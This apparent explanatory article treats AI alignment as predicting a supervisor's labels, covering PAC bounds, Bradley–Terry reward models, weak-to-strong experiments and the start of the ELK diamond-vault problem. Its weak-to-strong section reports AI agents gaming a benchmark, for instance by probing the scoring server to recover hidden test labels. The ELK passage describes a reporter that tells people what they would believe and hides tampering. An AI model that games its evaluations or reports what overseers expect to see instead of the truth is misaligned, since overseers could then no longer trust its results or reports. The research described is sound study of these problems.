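# Which alignment targets can be treated as predicting a supervisor's labels

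## What it means to model alignment as label prediction

AI alignment is the problem of getting AI systems to behave as people intend. Much of the work on it relies on supervised learning, in which a model learns from labeled examples. People label things a system might do as good or bad, allowed or forbidden, or better or worse than an alternative, and a model learns to predict the labels for cases nobody has judged. Companies use this method to train chatbots on the judgments of hired annotators and to build content filters and automatic graders.

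*Label prediction* means modelling alignment as learning a function that reproduces a supervisor's judgments. The *supervisor* is the person, group or model whose judgments serve as training labels. The *target* is what people want the trained system to get right. The approach works to the extent that the labels capture the target, which varies from task to task. Some tasks have a *ground truth*, a correct answer that exists independently of the supervisor's opinion. For example, a patient whose chest X-ray is being labelled either has pneumonia or does not. A label on a joke, however, may reflect only the supervisor's taste.

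### The formal set-up

Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David (2014), in *Understanding Machine Learning*, introduce classification through a traveller on a Pacific island, who has to work out from the papayas already tasted which others will be good, going by colour and softness. An alignment problem of this form has the same parts:

- inputs x, such as messages, or prompts paired with responses, which arrive according to a probability distribution D that the learner does not know;
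- a supervisor, who returns a label y for each input in a sample, in the simplest case 1 or 0;
- a class H of functions from inputs to labels, among which the learner searches;
- a loss, which puts a number on each mistake. For yes-or-no labels it is usually 1 for a wrong label and 0 for a right one, so the average loss of a function h over D is the probability that h mislabels a new input.

The learner cannot compute that probability without knowing D, but it can compute the share of mistakes on the labelled sample. The natural procedure, empirical risk minimisation, is to pick a function in H that makes the fewest mistakes on that sample. This goes wrong if H contains too broad a range of functions. For example, a function that memorises the sample and outputs 0 everywhere else makes no mistakes on the sample, but if half of all inputs should be labelled 1, it can be wrong half the time.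 The usual remedy is to restrict H before seeing any data.

PAC ("probably approximately correct") learning turns this into a guarantee. A class H is PAC learnable if some algorithm can meet any permitted error ε and chance of failure δ. Given m independent labelled examples from any distribution D, the algorithm must return a function with error at most ε, with probability at least 1 − δ. The number m may depend on ε and δ but not on D. This is the *realizable* version, which assumes that some function in H labels everything correctly. The *agnostic* version drops that assumption and guarantees only an error at most ε above that of the best function in H.

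Much of current practice fits the same frame. *Alignment via Generalization* (Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua, 2026) describes language model pre-training, fine-tuning on labelled data and reinforcement learning on reasoning tasks as PAC problems that differ in the loss and the distribution. It also states that the guarantee covers only new inputs from the same distribution under the same loss. A model can reach the lowest achievable expected loss and still fail at its task if the loss barely penalises a serious violation or the distribution rarely produces situations where the violation matters.

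Most AI systems do more than attach labels. A *policy* is a rule, possibly random, that maps a prompt or situation to an output or action. A yes-or-no classifier is a policy with two outputs, but a chatbot can write many different texts, and many of them may be good replies to the same prompt. Hanneke, Wang and Xu (2026), in *Towards a theory of inference-time alignment with unknown rewards*, therefore label the pair of prompt and response. Their reward functions r(x, y) give 1 to an acceptable response and 0 to an unacceptable one. The learner has to select an acceptable response from several candidates, and it can learn to do so from finite data exactly when a property of the reward class, which they call the alignment dimension, is finite.

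### A filter for a clearly written rule

Suppose an online forum's only rule is that messages may not contain telephone numbers. A moderator labels a sample of messages as breaking the rule or not. The forum's engineers have one million candidate filters, one of which is perfect, and they want one that errs on at most 1% of new messages. They accept a 5% risk of choosing a worse one. How many messages must the moderator label?

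Call a filter bad if its error exceeds 1%. A bad filter agrees with the moderator on one random message with probability below 0.99, and on m independent messages with probability below 0.99^m, which is at most e^(−0.01m). There are at most a million bad filters, so the chance that any of them agrees with all m labels is at most 1,000,000 × e^(−0.01m). Setting this to 5% and solving for m gives the general formula

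m ≥ (ln|H| + ln(1/δ)) / ε

where |H| is the number of candidates. Here that is (13.82 + 3.00) / 0.01, or about 1,682 labelled messages. With that many, the engineers can take any filter that agrees with every label.

The number of labels needed is small and grows slowly with the number of candidates. A trillion candidates would need about 3,063 labels at an allowed error of 1%, but reducing that error to 0.1% would require ten times as many. The calculation rests on several assumptions, and each can fail separately.

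1. One candidate is perfect. If none is, the engineers need the agnostic guarantee, and the standard bound for it, 2 ln(2|H|/δ)/ε², comes to about 350,000 labels. Even then, if the best candidate errs on 8% of messages, the chosen one may err on 9%.
2. The moderator applies the rule correctly. Suppose the moderator overlooks numbers spelled out in words, which occur in 3% of messages, and one candidate makes exactly the same mistake. The learner will come within 1% of the moderator and so will err on between 2% and 4% of messages by the written rule. More labels move it towards 3%, never towards zero.
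3. The labelled messages are independent draws from one distribution, and future messages come from that distribution too. Once users notice the filter and start disguising digits, the guarantee lapses.
4. The engineers drew up the list before they saw the labels. If they add a filter because it happens to fit the sample, the count of candidates no longer means anything.
5. The learner can find a filter that agrees with every label. A computer can try a million filters one by one. It cannot do so with every possible setting of a neural network.
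6. All mistakes count alike, whether the filter deletes an innocent message or lets a telephone number through.

The 5% is the chance of drawing an unlucky sample, and is unrelated to the filter's confidence about any one message.

When H is infinite, learning theorists use the VC dimension, named after Vladimir Vapnik and Alexey Chervonenkis, instead of counting candidates. It is the size of the largest set of inputs that functions in H can label in every possible way. For example, H is infinite if it contains all filters that flag every message scoring above some cut-off, since the cut-off can be any real number. Its VC dimension is 1, because a single message can be flagged or passed depending on the cut-off, but no cut-off flags the lower-scoring of two messages and passes the higher. In yes-or-no classification, a class is PAC learnable exactly when its VC dimension d is finite. The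 number of examples needed then grows roughly in proportion to d/ε in the realizable case and d/ε² in the agnostic case.

Such bounds are of little use for large neural networks. A network with a billion 16-bit parameters belongs to a finite class, but the formula above would require more than a trillion labels for an error of at most 1%, and networks often generalise from far fewer. Developers therefore rely on testing. If the engineers choose a single filter and then test it on 299 fresh messages without finding a mistake, they can be 95% confident that its error is at most 1%, the same guarantee as before. Most of the 1,682 labels were needed because the engineers were searching through a million candidates. Testing a single filter avoids the need for those extra labels, but the test labels must still be correct and future messages must be like the tested ones.

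### A predicted label is not yet a decision

The promise limits how many mistakes the filter makes, but not which kind. If one message in a hundred breaks the rule, a filter that passes everything has an error of 1% and meets the standard. The learner would almost certainly discard that filter, since a sample of 1,682 messages should contain about 17 violations, and the filter would miss them all. A filter that misses one violation in ten is harder to catch. Its error is 0.1%, and it would agree with the whole sample nearly one time in five. Whether the forum should mind depends on how much harm a leaked telephone number does compared with deleting an innocent message.

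In *Misaligned by Design*, Autor, Caplin and colleagues (2025) study a classifier that looks for pneumonia in chest X-rays, assuming that missing a case is 99 times as bad as raising a false alarm. Let q be the probability that the patient has pneumonia, given the image. If a false alarm counts as a loss of 1, declaring the patient healthy has an expected loss of 99q, and declaring the patient ill has an expected loss of 1 − q. Declaring the patient ill is therefore at least as good whenever q is at least 1%. If q is 5%, the most likely label is "healthy", but the right decision is to flag the image.

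Engineers often try to close this gap by weighting the training loss, so that the loss for a missed case is 99 times as large. To test whether this helps, Autor and colleagues trained one set of networks with the weighted loss and another with the ordinary loss, then used a formula to adjust the second set's predicted probabilities for the same weighting. They scored both sets on new images using the weighted loss, which should have favoured the networks trained on it. Over five runs, the adjusted networks had an average loss of 0.749, about 7% lower than the weighted networks' 0.805, and they did better at every stage of training in every run. The adjusted networks' final classifications were also more useful by the 99-to-1 standard, scoring 0.309 against 0.292. In the other tasks, which covered three more chest conditions and two sets of everyday images, later adjustment again gave a lower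 weighted loss on average, although the resulting decisions were equally good for two of the chest conditions.

Their explanation is that the weights push the network's choices in the right direction but give it less reason to learn how patients differ. Under 99-to-1 weights, the best output is about 92% for a patient whose true probability is 10%, and 99% for a patient at 50%. These outputs are so close that the network gains little by learning to tell the two patients apart. Autor and colleagues note that the effect reverses for probabilities close to 0 or 1, so weighted training might do better on tasks where the early learning is very easy. Engineers still have to account for the weights, because networks that trained on the ordinary loss and received no adjustment did clearly worse on the weighted loss than networks trained with the weights.

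The system therefore has to account for how bad each error is, and this evidence suggests doing so after the prediction. This matters for modeling alignment as label prediction because the labels don't contain that information. A radiologist gives the same label, "pneumonia", whether one kind of error is 99 times as bad as the other or only twice as bad. A million more labeled X-rays would not reveal the right ratio, so somebody has to supply it. Even a system aligned in this modest sense needs a probability for each label, a statement of how bad each error is, and a rule that combines the two.

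### From pairwise choices to scores

Annotators who judge chatbot responses often see two replies to the same prompt and pick the better one. The Bradley–Terry model turns such choices into scores. It supposes that every response y to a prompt x has a hidden score r(x, y), and that an annotator prefers y₁ to y₂ with probability

P(y₁ preferred to y₂) = σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

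Two responses with equal scores are equally likely to be chosen. A lead of 1 gives the higher-scoring response a 73% chance of being chosen, and a lead of 3 gives it 95%. Developers fit a neural network r to make the observed choices as probable as possible, by minimising the average of −ln σ(r(winner) − r(loser)). The result is a *reward model*, which can score responses no annotator has seen. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes the procedure as logistic regression on reward differences. Logistic regression is a simple classifier, and here its input is a pair of responses and its label is the winner.

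The formula uses only the differences between scores, so adding 10 to the scores of all replies to one prompt changes no predicted choice. A reply that scores 4 on one prompt may therefore be no better than a reply that scores 2 on another. Neither score shows whether the reply is good, because a comparison produces a winner even when both replies are bad. *ResponseRank* (2025) notes that, for a fixed set of items, comparisons determine the scores only up to a shared constant, and only if chains of comparisons link the items.

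If people choose as the formula assumes, enough comparisons recover the true score differences, and *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* (2026) cites a long line of statistical work showing this. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists the formula's assumptions: preferences are transitive, a single number captures them, only the difference in scores matters, and it makes no difference which annotator is choosing. It adds that real data often violate these conditions. For example, if one annotator ranks three replies A, B, C, another ranks them B, C, A, and a third ranks them C, A, B, then two of the three prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A. No scores can reproduce these majorities, and the best fit gives all three replies the same score. A different failure occurs if half the annotators always choose the blunt reply and the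 other half always choose the gentle one. The model then scores the two replies equally, as it would if every annotator were indifferent.

### How a label relates to the target

Whether that last result is a defect depends on what the annotators' choices were meant to do. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026) distinguishes three roles for annotators in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which fits a reward model to human judgments and then trains a chatbot against it. Annotators can extend the designers' judgment to cases the designers have no time for, provide evidence about some matter, or exercise authority on behalf of a wider population. These roles correspond to three relations between a label and its target, and the forum can illustrate each.

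The label may be *evidence of a fact*, such as whether a message contains a telephone number. A moderator's label can then be wrong, and if two moderators disagree, one of them has made a mistake. Asking more moderators helps if each is right more often than not and they don't all make the same mistakes. The fact may also be about people, such as what share of members would find a message offensive. If 70% of a representative sample call it offensive, the target is that split, so the other 30% should not be averaged away as error. Coyne therefore accepts the majority label alone for objective facts but asks for the percentage when the target is a community's opinion.

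The label may also *make the answer right*. Suppose a forum's owner wants off-topic messages removed, and "off-topic" means whatever the owner would call off-topic. There is then no further fact that the owner could get wrong. In practice the standard is usually somewhat idealised. It might be what the owner would decide after reading the whole thread and when feeling well. Moderators who work for the owner are guessing at that verdict, and the owner may overrule them whenever they guess wrong. Coyne finds this arrangement in OpenAI's InstructGPT project of 2022. Its researchers wrote that they were aligning the model to their own preferences, and they used 75% agreement with their own judgments as a soft cut-off in choosing annotators.

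A label can also be *one party's vote*. If the members of the forum are to decide whether to allow political jokes, each label counts because of who gives it, whether or not it is correct by some outside standard. Coyne compares annotators in this position to a "mini-legislature". They need to be a random or representative selection, and the designers must have agreed to be bound by their decisions. Dropping annotators who disagree with the designers is sensible quality control when the designers' judgment is the standard, but here it would exclude voters because of their views. Even a perfect prediction of one member's vote doesn't settle the question, which also requires a rule for combining votes.

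Annotators often do not know which relation is supposed to hold. InstructGPT's annotators had instructions to make sure that outputs were "helpful, truthful, and harmless", and Coyne points out that a conscientious annotator could read this as a request for company policy, personal opinion or community standards. Labels given under such instructions mix these readings, and a model that predicts the labels well has learned the mixture. Sometimes the relation itself is disputed. Moral realists hold that facts make moral verdicts correct or incorrect, and anti-realists deny this.

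### Six questions about a target

The telephone-number filter is about as well suited to label prediction as a task can be. Harder cases differ from it in various ways, and the answers to six questions show how.

1. *Is there something the label is evidence of?* For the filter there is, namely the characters in the message. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua give formal mathematics as an exceptional case, in which a sound proof checker tests for exactly what people want, a valid proof. Where there is no such fact, "the supervisor made a mistake" has to mean something else, for instance that the supervisor would take the verdict back on reflection.

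2. *Can the supervisor tell?* A fact can exist and be too well hidden, too technical or too laborious for the supervisor to check. A perfect predictor of the labels then reproduces the supervisor's errors, like the filter that overlooks spelled-out numbers. A model may also do better than its supervisor, and researchers measure by how much with the performance gap recovered, the share of the distance between a weak supervisor and a strong model trained on true labels that training on the weak labels closes.

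3. *Does one label settle which outputs are acceptable?* "Breaks the rule" rules out "does not break the rule". A demonstration, meaning one acceptable output for a given input, leaves the status of every other output open. A pairwise choice does not even establish that the winner is acceptable.

4. *Will the predictor be used on inputs like those labelled?* PAC guarantees assume so. Users who adapt to a filter break the assumption from outside. A system can also break it unaided: a policy trained to score highly on a reward model may drift towards outputs unlike any that annotators saw, and an agent that acts in steps creates, with each step, the situation it faces next.

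5. *Is average error the right measure?* It is in a low-stakes setting, where any single error does little harm. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua describe a self-driving model that learns to predict human trajectories and, on meeting a rare hazard, gives even odds to hitting it and to going round it. To put illustrative numbers on this, let hazards appear in one scene out of 10,000. Compared with a model sure to go round, the even odds cost ln 2, or 0.69, in that scene and 0.00007 on average. A gain of 0.0001 in predicting how far drivers drift within a wide lane more than makes up for it, and the more dangerous model gets the better score. Their proposal is to give each requirement its own loss, its own distribution of situations and its own threshold, so that smoother lane-keeping cannot buy off a collision.

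6. *Would other supervisors agree?* Any competent reader finds the same telephone numbers. Where competent supervisors differ, a guarantee about predicting one supervisor's labels holds for that supervisor only, and somebody has to decide whose labels to collect before there is anything to predict.

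## Weak-to-strong experiments: a strong model learns from a weak model's labels

Weak-to-strong experiments test how far a model can outperform the supervisor whose labels it learned from. A small model acts as the supervisor, and a larger model learns from its labels. The researchers know the true answers, so they can check whether the larger model copied the small model's mistakes.

These experiments are about as close to pure label prediction as alignment research gets. Most use questions with two answers, one of which is correct. Researchers usually test the strong model on new questions of the same kind and count its mistakes. The main difficulty is that the supervisor often cannot identify the correct answer.

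### The design and its first results

Researchers at OpenAI introduced the design in 2023. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, wanted to know how people could supervise AI systems whose work they cannot evaluate, such as a program with a million lines of complicated code. They had no superhuman systems to test, so they studied the gap between two existing models instead. All their models had already learned from large amounts of text (pretraining), and the researchers then trained them further on a particular task (fine-tuning). For each task they produced three models:

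1. The *weak supervisor* is a small model that they fine-tuned on true labels. It then labelled a fresh set of examples, with some mistakes.
2. The *strong student* is a large model that they fine-tuned only on the weak supervisor's labels.
3. The *strong ceiling* is the same large model after fine-tuning on true labels. It shows what the large model can do with perfect supervision.

The performance gap recovered (PGR) compares the three:

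PGR = (student − weak supervisor) / (strong ceiling − weak supervisor)

Suppose the weak supervisor gets 60% of test questions right, the ceiling model 90% and the student 75%. The student has closed 15 points of a 30-point gap, so the PGR is 0.5. A PGR of 0 means the student is no better than its supervisor, and a PGR of 1 means it does as well as if it had learned from true labels.

Burns and his co-authors used models from the GPT-4 family, the largest of which used about ten million times as much pretraining compute as the smallest. On standard language tasks, GPT-4 typically recovered about half of the gap when a GPT-2-level model supervised it. The researchers then added a *confidence loss*, an extra training term that rewards the student for confident predictions, so that it can keep its own answer where it disagrees with a weak label. This raised the typical PGR to nearly 0.8.

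The other two tasks needed different methods. On chess puzzles, the best results came from a chain of models of increasing size, each labelling examples for the next. In reward modelling, students had to predict which of two ChatGPT responses people preferred, and they recovered little of the gap. More training on relevant unlabelled text helped, but still left them far from the ceiling. No method worked well on all three tasks, and Burns and colleagues concluded that ordinary training on human feedback would probably scale poorly to superhuman models.

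Burns and colleagues suggest that students outperform their supervisors because a large pretrained model already knows much of what the task requires, so the weak labels only have to show it which task people want done. In an example from *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025), a student that starts at 60% accuracy may reach 75% after learning from a supervisor with 70% accuracy. This is possible if the two models know different things. *On the Mechanisms of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) analyzes a mathematical model of such a case, in which the student has a difficult general skill from pretraining, the teacher supplies the easier task-specific skill, and the student ends up with both.

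Burns and colleagues describe two ways their experiments may be easier than the real problem. The first is *imitation saliency*. A large model may not already represent the mistakes a small model makes, whereas future systems will probably represent human judgment very well. Those systems could then more easily become human simulators, which answer with what people would believe. The second is *pretraining leakage*. The student's pretraining data included text by people who were good at these tasks, so the weak labels only had to draw out abilities it had already seen examples of. Superhuman abilities would have no such examples and might be harder to draw out.

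### Why measuring success takes true labels

In April 2026, Wen, Qiu and colleagues at Anthropic reported in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* what happened when they gave the weak-to-strong problem to AI agents. The weak teacher was a Qwen model with 0.5 billion parameters, and the strong student was a Qwen model with 4 billion. They built three binary classification tasks: which of two chat replies people preferred, whether an answer to a mathematics problem was correct, and whether a piece of code was correct.

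Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four earlier methods on the chat data, and their best PGR was 0.23. Nine agents running Claude Opus 4.6 then worked on the same data in parallel, shared their findings, and reached 0.97 within five days for about $18,000.

One of the agents' methods, with a PGR of 0.78, estimates how likely each weak label is to be wrong and relies more on the strong model's own prediction where the label looks unreliable. Another, with a PGR of 0.75, keeps only the half of the examples whose weak labels best fit the strong model's internal representation of which examples are alike. Both methods treat weak labels as evidence about the right answers, and the strong model can override that evidence.

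Wen and colleagues chose this problem because it is *outcome-gradable*, meaning that a test score shows how well a method works without anyone having to judge the reasoning behind it. They kept the true labels needed for scoring on a separate server, which received the agents' predictions and sent back the PGR.

Scoring students against the weak teacher's labels would not have shown which student was most accurate. Suppose the teacher answers 80% of yes-or-no questions correctly. A student that copies the teacher agrees with it every time. A better student, which also gets half of the remaining questions right, is 90% accurate but agrees with the teacher only 90% of the time. A perfect student agrees with it only 80% of the time. The teacher's labels therefore rank the three students in reverse order of accuracy. In *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*, Dorner, Nastl and Hardt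 (2024) prove that this reversal always happens when a yes-or-no classifier judges models that are right wherever it is right. People supervising a superhuman system would be in the teacher's position, without correct answers to check their labels against.

Even with an answer key, the agents found ways to score well without solving the problem. In the mathematics data, they noticed that the most common answer to a problem was often correct. In the coding data, they worked out which solutions came from the same model and which of these groups contained more correct code. They also wrote and ran tests on the code, which made both the teacher and the student unnecessary. Some agents recovered hidden test labels by changing one prediction at a time and checking whether the score rose. The researchers had not foreseen these tricks. Methods that exploited patterns in the mathematics and coding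 data even did well on test questions that were harder or came from a different source, which would normally expose such shortcuts.

The chat data was less vulnerable to shortcuts, so the researchers used it for the main search. But the agents could submit predictions as often as they liked, and Wen and colleagues acknowledge that this effectively meant the test set was used to choose between methods. PAC guarantees don't hold under such a search, and the score of 0.97 probably overstates how well the winning method performs.

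The agents' best method also worked on new mathematics and coding data, which gave a fairer test. A second method worked on mathematics but failed on code. The researchers then tried the label-error estimation method on Claude Sonnet 4, using Anthropic's production training system. It improved the score by 0.5 points, which was within the noise. The larger model's own preferences between replies were too weak a signal to correct the labels, though the researchers suspect their way of asking for those preferences was too crude.

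### When a student is sure to improve on its teacher

These experiments show that students often beat their teachers, but not when they are bound to. In 2024, Charikar, Pabbaraju and Shiragur, in *Quantifying the Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, proved a guarantee for tasks where the label is a number, such as a price. They measure the distance between two sets of predictions by the average squared difference. A model's error is its distance from the truth, and the student's *misfit* is its distance from the teacher after it has trained on the teacher's labels. Under certain conditions,

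student's error ≤ teacher's error − misfit

If the teacher's error is 0.20 and the misfit is 0.05, the student's error is at most 0.15.

A student can gain by failing to match its teacher. Suppose a weak model estimates the value of a house from two photographs, giving 8 for one and 14 for the other, in units of £100,000, when the true value is 10. The strong model recognises the same house in both photographs, so it can give only one value for both. The value with the lowest mean squared error against the two weak labels is their average, 11. By the same measure, the teacher's error is (2² + 4²)/2 = 10, the student's misfit to the teacher's labels is (3² + 3²)/2 = 9, and the student's error is 1² = 1. The student could not reproduce the inconsistency between the two labels, so it avoided the error that the inconsistency caused.

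Now suppose the weak model labels both photographs 12. The student can match these labels exactly, and does, so its misfit is 0 and its error is the same as its teacher's. A student that can copy its teacher exactly therefore has no guaranteed gain, regardless of its prior knowledge.

The general proof treats each possible set of predictions as a point. The sets that the student can produce form a region, and training selects the point in that region closest to the teacher. The proof assumes that the region is *convex*, meaning that averaging any two points in it gives another point in it, and that it contains the truth (the realizability assumption). The line from the student to the teacher and the line from the student to the truth then meet at an angle of at least 90 degrees. So, by Pythagoras' theorem, the squared distance from the teacher to the truth is at least the sum of the squared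 lengths of those two lines.

Convexity holds if developers train only a network's linear last layer, but usually not if they train the whole network. Charikar and colleagues show that the bound still holds, with some extra error, if realizability fails slightly and the student can only come close to the truth, or if the student is trained on only a limited number of labels. In their experiments on artificial data and on predicting the properties of molecules, the student's gain was close to its misfit.

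Developers can calculate the misfit between the student and its teacher without true labels, which makes it attractive as a measure of progress. But they need true labels to confirm that the student can represent the truth. If it cannot, the misfit may come from the student's own errors.

### How far the guarantee extends to classification

Most alignment labels are categories, and classifiers usually train on cross-entropy, a loss that is large when the model gives the correct label a low probability. *Relating Misfit to Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization Beyond the Squared Loss* (Mulgund and Pabbaraju, 2025) extends the guarantee to cross-entropy, but only when training penalises the student most for giving a high probability to a label that the teacher considers unlikely. Ordinary training instead penalises the student most for giving a low probability to a label that the teacher considers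 likely.

The student's possible predictions must again form a convex set, and those of a standard logistic classifier do not. Mulgund and Pabbaraju therefore average the outputs of several such classifiers. This adds an error term that vanishes as the number of classifiers grows. In their experiments, 100 classifiers were enough for the gain to follow the misfit closely. Even then, the theorem only guarantees a lower cross-entropy, which means that the student's probabilities are better on average, but it may not get more answers right.

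For the ordinary loss, Yao, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, prove a weaker result:

teacher's error − C√d ≤ student's error ≤ teacher's error + C√d

The student may do better or worse than its teacher, and the most it can gain is C√d, where d is the disagreement between the two and C is a constant. Training the student on the teacher's labels reduces d, so the better the training succeeds, the less the student can improve on its teacher.

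Yao and colleagues prove a similar bound for calibration, which is the match between a model's stated probabilities and how often it is right. A student that closely imitates a badly calibrated teacher will be badly calibrated too. That would undermine decisions like the one about pneumonia, which depend on accurate low probabilities.

### Why a strong enough student ends up copying

In the theory, students improve on their teachers because they cannot reproduce all of the teachers' mistakes. Demski (2025), in a post also called *Weak-To-Strong Generalization*, argues that this improvement must disappear if the gap between student and teacher keeps growing. He compares the student to someone learning from a textbook full of typos. A student who considers only grammatical sentences cannot predict the typos, and so learns roughly what a corrected textbook would teach. A strong enough student,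 with enough labels, would learn to predict the typos as well.

The student needs to be much stronger than the teacher for this to happen, because a student may have all of its teacher's knowledge and still be unable to imitate it. Demski gives the example of a weak model that assigns equal probability to two hypotheses about a coin, that it always lands heads and that it always lands tails. If researchers draw each label from this model separately, they get a mixture of heads and tails. Neither hypothesis allows for a mixture, so a student that has only these two cannot predict the labels. It needs a third hypothesis that its teacher never had, that the coin is fair.

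How soon the student starts copying is an empirical question. Demski expects it to happen sooner if the student's pretraining data contain a lot of text by the weak model, since the student will already have learned how that model writes. He also notes that if weak labels work by drawing out what the student saw in pretraining, the best performance in the pretraining data is roughly the upper limit for the method. In many fields, that is the level of the best human experts.

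Demski's remedy is to treat weak labels as *virtual evidence*, which only changes the odds of a hypothesis. In standard Bayesian learning, an observation rules out every hypothesis that contradicts it. A weak label might instead double the odds of some claim from 2:1 to 4:1, which raises its probability from 67% to 80%. If every new label doubled the odds again, the student would still end up copying its teacher, only more slowly, so he also limits the total influence of all the labels.

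For example, the first label in favour of a claim might multiply its odds by 2, the next by the square root of 2, the next by the fourth root of 2, and so on. All the labels together could multiply the odds by at most 4. If the student starts with odds of 1:10 for a claim, its probability never rises above 29%, however many labels the teacher supplies. This differs from PAC learning, where more labels bring the learner closer to the supervisor and that counts as success.

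Demski describes the formal details as rushed and does not expect the remedy to help with superhuman performance or unfamiliar kinds of input. The remedy also requires someone to decide how much evidence the teacher's labels provide in total, which cannot be determined from the labels alone.

### Generated text and unfamiliar preferences

Most of these results concern yes-or-no questions. *A Pilot Study of Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Safety, Toxicity, and Legal Reasoning* (Ye, Xiao and Hui, 2024) also tried the method on generated text, using small models from the GPT-1 and GPT-2 series. A weak model learned from non-toxic text and then wrote continuations of prompts, and a strong model, the student, trained on those continuations. The average toxicity score, measured with the automatic tool Perspective API, was 0.259 for the weak model, 0.222 for the student and 0.200 for the ceiling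 model, where lower is better.

The student closed 0.037 of a gap of 0.059, which is a PGR of 0.63. The paper gives the PGR as 0.373, but that is the share of the gap that remained. The improvement suggests that weak-to-strong generalization is not limited to classification. However, the improvement is only in toxicity, and a continuation can be non-toxic and still be useless.

The same researchers found a smaller effect in the yes-or-no task of recognising unsafe prompts. The weak model scored 0.725, the student 0.750 and the ceiling model 0.863, which gives a PGR of 0.18. Combining the labels of several weak models raised the student's score to 0.754, but the PGR fell to 0.17 because the weak labels improved by more than the student did.

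Reward modelling, the least successful of the original three tasks, has been tested more thoroughly. In *When In-Distribution Gains Fail* (May 2026), Le, Cao and colleagues measured how well students predict preferences from a different source. They used three datasets about helpfulness and three about harmlessness. Each time, they trained the teacher and the student on one dataset, then tested the student on new examples from that dataset and on the other two in the same category. The datasets differed in their prompts, response styles and annotator instructions. The students had about 8 billion parameters and the teachers between 1 and 2 billion.

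With ordinary weak-to-strong training, the students' accuracy averaged 1.01 percentage points below the ceiling on the dataset they had trained on and 6.37 points below it on the other datasets. Only 1.15 of those 6.37 points were due to the weak labels. The other 5.22 remained when the students learned from true labels, so most of that loss came from the change of dataset, which PAC guarantees do not cover.

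The good results on familiar data are also less impressive than they look, because the published figures imply that the teachers were never more than about five points below the ceiling. Gaps this small make the PGR erratic. One student beat its teacher by only 0.82 points but had a PGR of about 10.

Le and colleagues improved the results by penalising students whose internal representations moved too far from those they had after pretraining. This reduced the average shortfall on unfamiliar datasets to 5.45 points, of which the weak labels accounted for only 0.23, but one student still scored 2.61 points below its teacher on an unfamiliar dataset. Stopping the training early also helped in the setting where the researchers tried it, raising the student's lead over its teacher from 1.71 to 2.47 points on familiar data and from 1.46 to 3.80 points on one of the unfamiliar datasets. These findings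 fit the idea that weak labels mainly draw out abilities a student already has, and that too much training on the labels can damage those abilities.

### How many true labels a judge can save

Researchers needed true labels to find out whether any of these students had improved. Such labels are expensive, so developers often have another AI model judge the answers. Since the judge makes systematic mistakes, they may also collect true labels for a small sample, measure the judge's average error on it, and use that error to correct the judge's average score on a much larger sample.

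*ABC-Align* (Frankel, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) highlights a limit that Dorner and colleagues proved for such corrections. If the judge is no more accurate than the model it is judging, the correction can at most halve the number of true labels needed. An evaluation that would take 1,000 true labels without a judge still takes at least 500 with one, however many labels the judge provides.

If the judge's verdicts have correlation ρ with the true ones, the best possible correction has the same effect as multiplying the number of true labels by 1/(1 − ρ²). Dorner and colleagues show that ρ² is at most one half when the judge is right at least half the time but no more often than the model, so this factor is at most two.

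The saving in true labels can be much smaller. Suppose a model gets 90% of yes-or-no questions right, and a judge correctly assesses 85% of its right answers and 85% of its wrong ones. Out of 1,000 answers, 100 are wrong, and the judge rejects 85 of them. But it also rejects 135 of the 900 right answers, so most of its 220 rejections are mistaken. Here ρ² is about 0.26, and using the judge reduces the number of true labels needed from 1,000 to about 740.

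Dorner and colleagues checked the limit on a multiple-choice test of general knowledge and on expert comparisons of chatbot replies. When the judges gave yes-or-no verdicts, they reduced the number of true labels needed by more than a factor of two only where leading models of the time judged a much weaker one, Llama 2 7B. Larger reductions are also possible for strong models if judging is much easier than doing the task. With the most common correction method, a judge that makes half as many mistakes as the model it judges could reduce the number of true labels needed to as little as a quarter.

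The limit applies only to *unbiased* methods, whose estimates are correct on average. Frankel and colleagues accept some bias to reduce random error, though in training models rather than evaluating them. In one experiment, they trained a reward model using human labels for 1% of the examples and, for the rest, labels from a simulated teacher that was wrong 20% of the time. The model reached 77% accuracy, compared with 70% for the best unbiased method and 64% for training on the human labels alone.

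The simulated teacher's mistakes were random, which made them relatively easy to average out. Frankel and colleagues also used a real teacher, a smaller reward model whose mistakes clustered around style, such as length and formatting. With human labels for 5% of the examples, their method reached 76%, compared with 72% for the unbiased method. Their method still needs the human labels to estimate the teacher's bias.

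## The diamond in the vault: facts the supervisor cannot see

In the weak-to-strong experiments, the researchers had the true answers and withheld them from the student. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021), a report for the Alignment Research Center, considers a harder case, in which people cannot find out the true answer but a model has in effect already worked it out. It calls getting the model to report such facts *eliciting latent knowledge* (ELK), and explains the task with a story about a diamond.

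### A vault that only an AI can operate

An AI guards a diamond in a vault with so many sensors and moving parts that its owners cannot operate it themselves. One part of the AI, the *predictor*, receives the camera footage so far and a possible sequence of actions, and predicts what the camera will show next. People judge whether the predicted footage looks good. A second model learns to predict their judgments, and the AI carries out the actions that score best.

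Some action sequences are too complicated for people to follow. One might let a thief put a picture of the diamond in front of the camera and then take the diamond. The footage would look perfect, so the plan would score well. But the predictor can predict this footage only if its calculations account for the picture, so the information people need is somewhere inside the predictor.

The owners add a *reporter*, which has access to the predictor's internal calculations and answers questions such as "Is the diamond still in the room?" They train it on human answers about simple cases, such as those where a weaker AI runs the vault and any tampering is obvious, and hope it will also answer correctly in complicated ones. Christiano and his co-authors consider only questions with a plain factual answer, so disputes about values or definitions do not arise.

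Training could produce either of two reporters:

- The *direct translator* converts the predictor's representation of the world into human terms. If the predictor records what is at every point in space, the translator finds the diamond's position and reports whether it is inside the vault.
- The *human simulator* takes only the actions and the footage, and works out what a person would conclude from them.

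If a thief has put up the picture, the direct translator answers that the diamond is gone and the human simulator answers that it is safe. *Clarifying what ELK is trying to achieve* attributes the problem to the reporter doing its own reasoning, much as a person would, and ignoring what the predictor has worked out. The human simulator can give its answer without any wish to please people.

### Why the labels cannot separate the two reporters

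Suppose first that people label only cases they understand, and make no mistakes.

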